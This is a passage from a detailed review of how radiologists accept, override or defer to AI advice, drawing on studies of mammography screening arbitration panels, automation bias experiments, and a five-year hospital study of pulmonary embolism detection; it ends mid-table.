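A lack of explanation cannot be the only reason radiologists ignore AI, because the lung radiologists received no more explanation than the breast radiologists did. Time may have mattered, since each breast radiologist evaluated over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each. The task may have mattered too. The lung radiologists struggled most with finding small nodules, which a mark directly helps with. The breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant, and a bare mark offers little help with that. Nishikawa's readers had the same difficulty with CAD marks.

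Lebovitz and colleagues studied how radiologists worked and didn't measure how often they were right, so ignoring the AI may have barely reduced the breast radiologists' accuracy.

A lack of explanation may also encourage signal dependence neglect. A radiologist who sees only a probability of 40% cannot tell whether it reflects a patch they had already noticed or something new. The radiologists who used CheXpert therefore had to guess how much of its output repeated what they had seen.

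### Fear of being sued

Clinicians may accept or reject AI advice for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. A radiologist might resist the advice to avoid seeming less skilled than the software and easier to replace, but the chest X-ray experiment did not test this. Legal liability has been studied more, and most of the evidence suggests that radiologists have reason to follow an AI that flags something.

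Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants, who considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* adds that mock jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had agreed with the radiologist. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, giving participants the AI's error rates made them judge the radiologist less harshly. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Radiology Business that the consequences of disagreeing with AI give radiologists an incentive not to.

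A radiologist worried about lawsuits would therefore hesitate to dismiss an AI's flag. They might readily report something the AI had cleared, since an unnecessary follow-up test probably carries less legal risk than a missed cancer. Liability could explain why clinicians override an AI's negative reads, but it does not explain well why radiologists dismissed correct CAD marks.

Agarwal and colleagues tested an extreme form of this caution, in which radiologists raise their estimates after seeing the AI's but never lower them, for example by always reporting the higher of the two probabilities. The data did not fit this rule. When the AI gave a finding a very low probability, the radiologists lowered their estimates on average, and these were the cases in which the AI clearly helped them.

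The test rules out a strict refusal to lower estimates, but not a milder reluctance. The participants also knew they were reading X-rays of past patients, so a missed finding could not lead to a lawsuit. Fear of liability could have a larger effect in a hospital, where, as one of the lung radiologists told Lebovitz and colleagues, "you're still responsible".

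## 2021 to 2026: screening panels that overruled AI-flagged mammograms

In several European breast screening programmes, an AI has read mammograms independently, alongside radiologists or in place of one of them. When the AI flags a mammogram, an arbitration panel can override it by deciding not to recall the woman. Some of these panels made decisions about patients' care. Others re-read old mammograms whose outcomes were already known, so researchers can count the cancers the panels dismissed.

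### Three readers in Stockholm

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, report the results of ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital from April 2021 to June 2022. Two radiologists and a commercial AI from the Korean company Lunit independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram as abnormal, two radiologists held a consensus discussion, the Swedish form of arbitration. They could see which of the three had flagged it, the AI's score for the woman, and an outline and score for each suspicious area. The hospital's 11 breast radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience.

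Because all three readers judged every woman, the team could work out what each combination of first readers would have led to.

| First readers | Women flagged | Recalls after discussion | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

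Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI would have found 11 more cancers with 73 fewer recalls. Using the AI as the only first reader would have found four fewer cancers than using two radiologists, and would have cut recalls by almost half. The panel still made the final decision and often knew that a radiologist had flagged the same woman, so this result does not show how the AI would perform alone. The hospital has since replaced one of its two readers with the AI, according to Imaging Technology News (2024).

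Panels recalled 40% of the women flagged by at least one radiologist, but only 27% of those flagged by the AI. Dembrower and colleagues suspected that when only the AI had flagged a woman, panel members were "nudged towards a negative decision" by knowing that two colleagues had seen nothing wrong.

### Signs of a stricter bar for the AI

In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues studied 54,991 women and grouped the flagged women according to which readers had flagged them.

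| Who flagged the woman | Women | Recalls | Cancers found | Share of recalls with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| The AI | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% |

Panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. Yet the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers from a third as many recalls. The AI had marked the right place in all 19 of those cancers. The gap is smaller but still large for invasive cancers alone, which were found in 13% of recalls after an AI flag and 3% after a radiologist's flag, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for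 Breast Cancer*.

When panels acted on the AI's flag alone, they raised 3.5 false alarms for each cancer they found. They also recalled 623 women whom radiologists had flagged and the AI had cleared, and found 18 cancers among them, with 34 false alarms for each. The Dutch recall figures imply that radiologists accept between 14 and 33 false alarms per cancer. So wide a gap between the AI's flags and the radiologists' would be odd if the panels had held both to the same standard. They seem to have wanted more convincing evidence before they acted on the AI's.

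But these are averages, and the panel's standard depends on how it treats borderline cases. Suppose a panel recalls every woman whose chance of cancer it puts at 2% or more, whether a radiologist or the AI flagged her. The radiologists might flag many women just above that threshold, so 263 recalls find only nine cancers. The AI might flag 40 women with an alarming lump and a 45% chance of cancer, 46 just above the threshold, and 1,800 with plainly harmless calcifications. The panel would then recall 86 of the women the AI flagged and find about 19 cancers, as in Stockholm, without being any stricter about the AI.

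Outcomes for the 1,800 women whom panels dismissed after an AI-only flag could help decide between these explanations. If more than 3.4% of them, or about 61, had a cancer that further tests would have found, panels must have dismissed some women who were more likely to have cancer than some they recalled on a radiologist's flag. A smaller number would leave the question open. The dismissed women had no further tests at the time, so the trial could not count their cancers. Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up to look for those cancers.

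Even if panels held AI-only flags to a stricter standard, distrust of AI need not be the reason. When only the AI flagged a woman, two radiologists had read her mammogram and seen nothing, compared with one when the flag came from a single radiologist. A sensible panel would count the additional negative read as evidence. The team also acknowledged that the AI may detect signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. An experiment that hid the source of each flag from the panel could test for distrust directly.

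### The same decision in Aberdeen and Germany

A British evaluation produced figures very close to Stockholm's. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, which ran a different commercial AI on the mammograms of 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area in 2023. Two readers and, where necessary, arbitrators first made their decision without the AI. They saw its output only if it would have recalled a woman they had not, and two or three arbitrators then reviewed the case again. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German study that added a third AI product to double reading for 15,356 women. A consensus conference of the two readers and a programme director considered every woman whom either reader or the AI had flagged.

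The table compares how panels handled women whom only the AI had flagged or, in Aberdeen, women whom the AI had flagged and routine screening had not recalled. The German figures are the results for all three readers minus those for double reading.

| | AI flags | Recalls | Cancers found | Share of recalls with cancer | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 10 |
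| Aberdeen | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 20% | 8 |
| Germany | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 7% | 12 |

The German panels acted on about four times as large a share of the AI's flags but found only slightly more cancers per flag. If the panels in Stockholm and Aberdeen had dismissed many cancers that further tests could have found, the German panels should have found noticeably more per flag. This suggests that most of the dismissals were sound, but the evidence is weak because the three programmes used different AI systems and operating points and the numbers of cancers are small. The additional German recalls produced about 14 false alarms for each cancer found, which is at the favourable end of the Dutch range. However, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged in Germany were of a relatively low-risk type, so finding them early may matter less than finding an average cancer early.

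The Aberdeen arbitrators recorded why they dismissed the AI's flags. In 54% of dismissals, they compared the mammogram with earlier ones and saw no notable change. In another 30%, the marked area looked benign, and in 7% the AI had marked calcium in a blood vessel. In a few others, it had marked scars from earlier surgery.

The arbitrators spent no more than 30 seconds on 848 of the 1,345 women and recalled seven of them. They spent between one and five minutes on 130 women and recalled 24. A radiologist can recognise an unchanged calcification in seconds, so the quick decisions were not necessarily careless, and the hard cases evidently received more time. But de Vries and colleagues did not have three years of follow-up, so they could not tell how many of the quick dismissals were mistakes.

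During routine screening, arbitrators had decided not to recall four of the 11 women with cancer. They changed their minds when the AI's output prompted another look.

### A British study with 39 months of follow-up

Warren and colleagues had the follow-up data that these live studies lacked. They started with 50,000 women from two London screening centres, most of them screened in 2016, and excluded about 4,400, nearly all because the AI could not process their mammograms. Of the 45,602 who remained, 723 received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. Screening had found 352 of these cancers at the time, 136 were interval cancers, and 235 were next-round cancers.

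The researchers simulated each woman's screening twice. In the human arm, they used the decisions of her two original readers. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. Whenever the centre's rules called for arbitration, two present-day readers made a new arbitration decision. They made 8,732 of these decisions, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm.

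The 22 arbitrators were 18 radiologists and four specialist radiographers, all accredited to read for the British programme. Before arbitrating, they studied 100 training cases that showed the AI's decision and the right answer. They worked in pairs at their own clinical workstations. For each case, they first looked at the woman's mammograms, including any from her previous screen, and then saw the first reader's notes with either the second reader's notes or the AI's boxes.

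The table shows the share of each kind of cancer that either reader flagged before arbitration, and the share that led to a recall afterwards.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
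| All cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The 100% in the first row follows from the design, because the original readers had to flag these cancers for screening to find them. The next two rows cover the 371 cancers that the original screening missed. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 124 of these and the human arm had flagged 51. The arbitration panels kept 31 of the AI arm's flags (25%) and 21 of the human arm's (41%), which cut the AI arm's lead from 73 cancers to 10.

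Arbitration is meant to remove false alarms, and it did so in both arms. In the AI arm it removed about 3,900 false alarms but also dismissed 117 cancers, or one cancer for every 33 false alarms. In the human arm it removed about 2,300 and dismissed 56 cancers, or one for every 42. The AI arm was non-inferior to the human arm in both sensitivity and specificity, which was the study's main question. After accounting for women whose mammograms the AI could not process, the AI arm needed 46% fewer initial reads. It also needed 53% more arbitrations, but assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a read, total reading time still fell by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other.

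Using AI as the second reader therefore saved a good deal of work but did not lead to earlier diagnosis. Research without real arbitration panels could easily have missed this. In a companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the same Google system on 115,973 women at five British screening services. They calculated that replacing the second reader with the AI would raise cancer detection by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every recall and by 20.2% at those that arbitrate only disagreements, but they counted flags before arbitration. With real arbitrators, Warren and colleagues found a rise from 7.6 to 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, under 3%, which could have been due to chance.

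### The 93 cancers that panels dismissed

In the AI arm, panels dismissed 93 women with cancer whom the AI had flagged. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers and missed the other 80, of which 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers.

The AI had often marked the wrong place. Specialists had recorded the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
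|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only areas without cancer | 36 |

The 93 women averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer and 0.12 among women without it. A correct mark is easier to dismiss among several wrong ones, and Warren and colleagues suggest that the false marks contributed to the overrides.

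Arbitrators said they were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of these cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. Of the 21 who answered a survey at the end, 15 "somewhat trusted" the AI, five trusted it more than that, and one did not trust it at all. Twelve thought it unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications, and 12 thought it unreliable when the woman had earlier mammograms, which it could not analyse.

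Earlier mammograms were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. The arbitrators said these images had affected their decision in about two-thirds of the cases where they were available. Comparison with earlier images is therefore a plausible reason for many of the dismissals, as it was in Aberdeen. A marked area that looked the same three years earlier is less likely to be cancer, but a slow-growing tumour can also change little between screens.

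Panels dismissed 2,400 of the AI's flags, 93 on women with cancer and 2,307 on women without it. The 2,307 were 74% of the AI's false alarms. **About 4% of the dismissed women had cancer**, compared with 20% of the women whom panels recalled in the AI arm. The arbitrators were therefore fairly good at telling the AI's correct flags from its false alarms, though the 20% also includes women whom both readers had flagged. A 4% chance of cancer is still about two and a half times the average for women in the study.

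### Whether panels gave the AI's flags too little weight

The British figures can also be used for a version of the test that was not possible with Stockholm's. The AI had flagged about 437 women with cancer and 3,124 without. Subtracting these from the totals for the AI arm leaves the women whom only the first human reader had flagged. The results for that group are approximate because they depend on rounded percentages.

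| Who flagged the woman | Dismissals | Cancers among them | Recalls | Cancers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI, with or without the first reader | 2,400 | 93 (3.9%) | about 1,160 | about 344 (30%) |
| Only the first reader | about 1,580 | about 24 (1.5%) | about 620 | about 12 (2%) |

Women whom panels dismissed despite an AI flag were about twice as likely to have cancer as women whom panels recalled when only the first reader had flagged them. Panels could have caught more cancers with no more false alarms by recalling more of the women the AI flagged and fewer of those only the first reader flagged. The difference in cancer rates is consistent with arbitrators holding the AI's flags to a stricter standard, and it fits the pattern in Stockholm.

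This falls short of proof. The 2% rests on only about 12 cancers and, more importantly, the 3.9% includes cancers that the AI had not located. If the AI marked the right place in 57% of the 93 cancers, as it did among the 84 with a known location, only about 2.2% of the dismissed women had a correctly marked cancer, and the difference between the groups almost disappears. The first reader may also have suspected the wrong spot in some women, which would widen the difference again. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether an AI deserves credit for flagging a woman who has cancer when it marked a different part of her breast.

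An AI flag that marks the wrong spot may still deserve some credit, because a recalled woman has further imaging, which may reveal a cancer near the marked area or elsewhere in the breast. Kelly and colleagues found that when the AI flagged a woman with a future interval cancer, it marked the correct breast 88% of the time but the exact lesion only 58% of the time. For cancers found at the next screening round, the figures were 86% and 53%. The AI may also respond to features of the whole breast that a box cannot show. But arbitrators can act only on what they can see, and a box around normal tissue gives them little reason to recall a woman.

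### Whether the dismissals were mistakes

All 93 overrides were mistaken by the definition used so far, but the arbitrators should not necessarily have known better. The clearest errors were in the 13 cancers that the original screening had found, because someone had looked at the same mammogram and recalled the woman. Even these errors partly reflect ordinary disagreement between readers, since the human arm's panels, working without AI, dismissed 26 cancers that the original screening had found.

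In the other 80 cases, the original readers or their arbitrators had also decided not to recall the woman. Only a minority of interval cancers are visible on the earlier mammogram, even in hindsight. The share is probably higher among cancers that the AI flagged and located, but Warren and colleagues do not report how many of the 80 a reviewer who knew about the later diagnosis could see.

The AI may detect some cancers before radiologists can recognise them. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* followed 116,495 Norwegian women through at least three screening rounds. In breasts where screening eventually found a cancer, the average AI score was 19 two rounds earlier, 31 one round earlier and 83 when the cancer was found. In the same women's other breast, it was about 10, 8 and 5. The early difference is real, but an average of 31 is a much weaker signal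 than 83, and many healthy women must have scored 31 or higher. A panel that dismissed a woman with such a score might be judging the image reasonably while discarding useful information about her risk.

Panels also dismiss radiologists' flags on women who are later diagnosed with cancer. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Norwegian panels without AI dismissed 30,242 women whom at least one radiologist had scored as other than normal. Doctors later diagnosed 117 interval cancers and 277 cancers at the next screening round in this group, a rate of about 1.3%, compared with about 0.5% among women whom both radiologists had cleared. The Norwegian follow-up was shorter than the British, so the 1.3% cannot be compared directly with the 3.9% for dismissed AI flags. But the Norwegian results show that panels were dismissing some women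 with a raised risk long before AI was introduced.

In Norway, a recall also did not guarantee a diagnosis. Doctors recalled and examined 16,756 women without finding cancer, but 148 of them later had an interval or next-round cancer. The same would probably have happened to some of the 93 British women if panels had followed the AI, so the dismissals must have delayed fewer than 93 diagnoses, though nobody can say how many fewer. A delay can be serious. The interval cancers among the women dismissed in Norway had a median size of 20 mm, and 42% had spread to lymph nodes, compared with 13 mm and 22% for cancers found at the screen. Interval cancers tend to grow faster anyway, so only part of that difference is due to the delay.

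The panels avoided about 25 false alarms for each AI-flagged cancer they dismissed. That is within the Dutch range, so the benefit and harm of the dismissals were roughly equal. The ratio rises to about 44 if only the cancers that the AI had located are counted, and by that measure the dismissals did more good than harm. The panels could still have chosen better which 2,400 flags to dismiss, by recalling more of the women with a single, correctly placed mark, if they had been able to tell which marks those were.

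### Where the panels had good reason to override

The arbitrators' two complaints about the AI were largely accurate. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examined Norwegian mammograms that two AI systems had both scored in the top 5%. One system was a version of Lunit's software, which the Stockholm trial also used. In 120 women who remained free of cancer for up to six years, about 70% of the marks were on calcifications alone. In 120 women whose high-scoring mammograms did contain a cancer, the cancer appeared as calcifications alone in only 25%. About three-quarters of the calcifications marked in the cancer-free women were amorphous, meaning faint and hazy, but only 10 of the 120 cancers had amorphous calcifications. Arbitrators therefore have good reason to doubt AI marks on faint calcifications more than marks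 on masses, although faint calcifications are occasionally cancer.

Two experienced radiologists were much more willing to dismiss these false alarms when they had an earlier mammogram for comparison. They called 93% of the healthy women's marked areas normal when they had one and 58% when they did not. They knew that none of the women had cancer, which must have made them more willing to call an area normal, but that applied equally to both groups.

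The companion study by Kelly and colleagues is consistent with this. Among women attending for the first time, the AI would have recalled 7.1%, compared with 11.8% for the first human reader and 8.5% after arbitration, and it flagged more cancers than either. Among women who had been screened before, it also flagged the most cancers but had the highest recall rate. Panels have less reason to override the AI at a first screen, because radiologists lose an important advantage over it when they have no earlier mammogram for comparison.

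A panel may also be right to grow more sceptical when the AI starts flagging more women. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI in the background at two London screening services in 2023, using thresholds based on mammograms from years earlier. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Raising the thresholds lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10.0%. The AI still ranked mammograms about as well as before, but at the original thresholds a much larger share of its flags would have been false alarms. If arbitrators had kept recalling the same proportion of flagged women, they would have recalled many more who did not have cancer.

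### If the AI had decided alone

None of these studies let an AI recall women without a panel, but Kelly and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison between the AI alone and human readers. The AI flagged 54.1% of all cancers diagnosed within 39 months, with a specificity of 94.3%. The first human reader flagged 43.7%, with a specificity of 95.2%. The original screening, with two readers and arbitration, recalled about 47% of the women with cancer, with a specificity of about 97%.

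Compared with that full process, the AI alone would have flagged about 150 more women with cancer across the five services and raised about 2,800 more false alarms, or roughly 18 for each additional cancer. That ratio is within the Dutch range, so the AI alone might be about as good as two readers and a panel, or somewhat better. But it would have flagged roughly 130 women with interval or next-round cancers without marking the lesion. If recalling those women would not have led to a diagnosis, almost all of the AI's advantage would disappear.

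The comparison also puts the AI at a disadvantage because its operating points were set for a system whose flags would go to arbitration, where panels remove most false alarms. An AI meant to decide alone would need a higher operating point, which would reduce both its false alarms and the number of cancers it flagged. Its use as the only first reader in Stockholm suggests a middle course, in which the AI selects women for arbitration and radiologists make the final decision. This arrangement found nearly the same number of cancers as two radiologists did, even though the panels dismissed almost three-quarters of the AI's flags.

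Warren and colleagues' arbitrators knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, and the live studies in Stockholm, Aberdeen and Germany reported their results before anyone could count the interval cancers among dismissed women. In November 2026, England launched EDITH, a much larger live trial that cost £10 million and is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial was recruiting by early December, as The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports.

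## 2023 to 2026: radiologists who followed wrong AI advice, and how reliance changes with use

Clinicians also follow AI reads that are wrong. This limits the benefit of telling them to trust AI more, since a radiologist who accepts more of the correct reads will probably accept more of the wrong ones too. Researchers have studied this error mainly by deliberately showing clinicians wrong advice. Hospital records cover far more patients but rarely show whether the radiologist or the AI was right.

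### Planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with simulated suggestions that the radiologists thought came from a new AI. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

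| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists graded most of the wrongly labelled mammograms incorrectly. Nobody graded the mammograms unaided, so some of these errors might have happened anyway.

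The same radiologists also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. If the rates in the table hold for the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group was right on about 62% of them and the very experienced group on about 71%. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have been right on 70%.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, analyzed five radiologists who read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with invented AI results. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The AI results were wrong for 12 patients, with four cancers labeled normal and eight healthy patients labeled abnormal. The radiologists missed the four cancers 2.7% of the time without AI, and between 21% and 33% of the time when the cancers were labeled normal, depending on how the researchers presented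 the result. False alarms on the eight healthy patients rose from 51% without AI to between 81% and 86% with the wrong results. The size of these effects is uncertain because the study had only five radiologists and four cancers labeled normal, but the comparison with unaided readings of the same X-rays makes it clear that the wrong advice did harm.

In one session, the radiologists believed that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. They accepted the AI's false alarms slightly more often when they thought the result would stay (86.0% versus 80.5%). This supports the idea that fear of liability makes radiologists more likely to accept an AI's flags, although nobody in the experiment could be sued.

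Inexperienced readers may be easier to mislead because they have less knowledge to check the advice against. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, gave nine radiologists brain scans on which a commercial AI had sometimes marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. The least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at 63% of these spots without AI, but at only 23% with the false marks. For the most experienced readers, the figure was 63% both with and without AI. But the AI also helped the least experienced readers find every real aneurysm, up from 69% without it.

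All these experiments used far more AI errors than a radiologist would normally see. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, warns against applying the figures from Dratsch and colleagues directly to practice for this reason, and because the AI was simulated. A high error rate exaggerates how often wrong advice misleads radiologists overall. But readers who notice several errors may become wary, so any one wrong suggestion could be less likely to mislead them than a radiologist who has seen an AI be right hundreds of times in a row.

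### Explanations that make advice more persuasive

Clinicians might be better at rejecting wrong AI answers if they could see why the AI had reached them. An online experiment in 2022 tested two kinds of explanation on 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most of them still in training. For each of eight chest X-rays, the physicians looked at the image and then saw a diagnosis that supposedly came from an AI. Six of the diagnoses were right and two were wrong. Some physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis, while others saw a typical X-ray of the same disease for comparison.

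| | Box around the relevant area | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians correct when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians correct when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on the advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |

The boxes led physicians to accept more correct advice but did not help them detect wrong advice. The small difference in the second row could be due to chance. Physicians also agreed with advice faster when they saw a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. The boxes seem to have made the advice more convincing without making it easier to check.

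Overall, physicians who saw boxes were right about 76% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI. Those who saw comparison X-rays were right about 71% of the time. Trusting the AI more helped here because three-quarters of its advice was correct. The same trust would have helped less if the AI had been wrong more often.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a smaller 2026 study, led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers changed 30% of a real AI's recommendations by one category. Radiologists who saw the altered advice before making their own decision followed it in 36% of cases. When they decided first, they still abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 34% of cases. More encouragingly, heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI cut both figures to about 18%.

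The heatmaps may have helped because one that highlights normal tissue can expose a bad recommendation. But every radiologist saw them in the last of three sessions, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Radiologists drew the boxes in the 2022 experiment to look plausible, and a real AI's explanation of a wrong answer may be less convincing.

### Cancers that the AI did not mark

AI can also mislead readers by leaving a cancer unmarked. In the CAD era, readers using the software missed more of the cancers it had left unmarked than readers without it, but these were different groups of readers. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) compared the same readers with and without AI and tracked their eyes. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms unaided and then again six weeks later with Lunit's AI.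 The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had marked.

On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also made slightly fewer eye fixations, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the researchers, who attributed the overlooked cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses." Correct AI output did not change how the readers searched.

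Reduced search probably explains only part of the drop in sensitivity, which fell by nearly half while the fixation rate fell by about 6%. Some readers may have looked at the cancer, found it slightly suspicious and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. Asking such readers to search more thoroughly would not help, because they have already seen the cancer.

The readers handled false marks much better. Their specificity on the 14 healthy women with false marks rose from 21% to 39%. The AI displayed a score from 0 to 100 with each mark, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman with three marks, none scoring above 35. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, and two did with it.

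Whether such an AI does more good than harm depends on how many cancers it misses. If it missed 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity on those fell by 32 points, sensitivity on the other 90% would have to rise by about 3.6 points to compensate, which may well be achievable. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking study of mammography, radiologists with AI were more accurate and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The same narrowing of attention can therefore help when the AI has marked the cancer and hurt when it has not.

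AI does not always shorten the search either. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, radiologists took longer when the software displayed boxes. And a week after Taib's results appeared in *Radiology*, the same journal published a study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists, according to Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

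### Second readers who saw an AI's marks or a colleague's

Radiologists may defer to any earlier opinion, not only to an AI's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers and made the final decision. For each woman, they saw boxes drawn by either a commercial AI or one of five other radiologists, chosen at random. The boxes looked the same, and the second readers learned their source in only half of the cases.

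The researchers counted 1,760 final decisions, each about one breast.

| What the first reader had done | Decisions | Second reader agreed | Second reader disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the cancer | 316 | 303 | 13 |
| Missed the cancer | 52 | 32 | 20 |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 201 | 193 |
| Correctly cleared the breast | 998 | 943 | 55 |

Second readers failed to detect 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. Some of these were probably too faint for them to find alone, but without unaided reads we can't separate those from the ones they missed because they trusted the first reader. Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had found as first reader, but none that another radiologist had marked.

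The second readers had grounds for some of their apparent distrust of the AI. Its specificity was only 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers, and the second readers knew about its general performance. After accounting for whether the first read was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first, mainly because the second readers removed so many of its false alarms. Their changes raised accuracy from 74.0% to 80.8% when the AI read first, and from 84.5% to 85.0% when a radiologist did.

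Along with those false alarms, the second readers dismissed 13 cancers. Final sensitivity was 85.2% when an AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did. Without those dismissals, the first figure would have been roughly 92%. Second readers corrected errors more often when they knew who had read first (19.1% of cases against 13.6%), but seven of the 13 dismissals also came from cases in which they knew.

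The set contained far more cancer than ordinary screening, and the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. Still, the same four radiologists overlooked cancers the AI missed and dismissed its correct marks, so the two errors don't come from two different kinds of radiologist.

### Five years of looking for clots in the lung

An experiment lasts a few sessions, which may be too short for radiologists to learn how far to trust an AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers five years of AI use in a large American hospital system. The AI checked CT scans of patients with suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The three largest of the eight sites began using it in 2019, and the last began in 2022. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan up the radiologist's queue and displayed an orange alert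 with a heatmap, but radiologists had almost always opened the scan before the alert arrived.

Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative reads and 84% of its positive ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative reads more readily. But this gap would appear even if radiologists were always right, because only about one scan in ten showed a clot. A review they cite found that AI averaged 88% sensitivity and 86% specificity. With clots that rare, an AI with those averages would be right on more than 98% of its negative reads and only 41% of its positive ones. The hospital's AI must have raised far fewer false alarms, since it flagged only 10.7% of scans. Radiologists overrode it about equally often in each direction, rejecting a flag on 1.7% of scans and diagnosing a clot that the AI had not flagged on 1.6%.

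Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive reads in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. The rate at which they diagnosed clots despite a negative read stayed at 2–3% throughout.

### Learning or growing deference

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations for the fall in rejections. Radiologists may have learned from later events that the AI's flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking the flags as carefully and deferred to them. Both would produce the same fall, but they would have different effects on patients.

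Suppose 85 of every 100 flags are real clots, and radiologists at first reject 17 of these and 13 of the 15 false alarms, for a total of 30 rejections. Two very different changes could reduce that total to 12.

| | Real clots rejected | False alarms rejected | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 17 | 13 | 19 |
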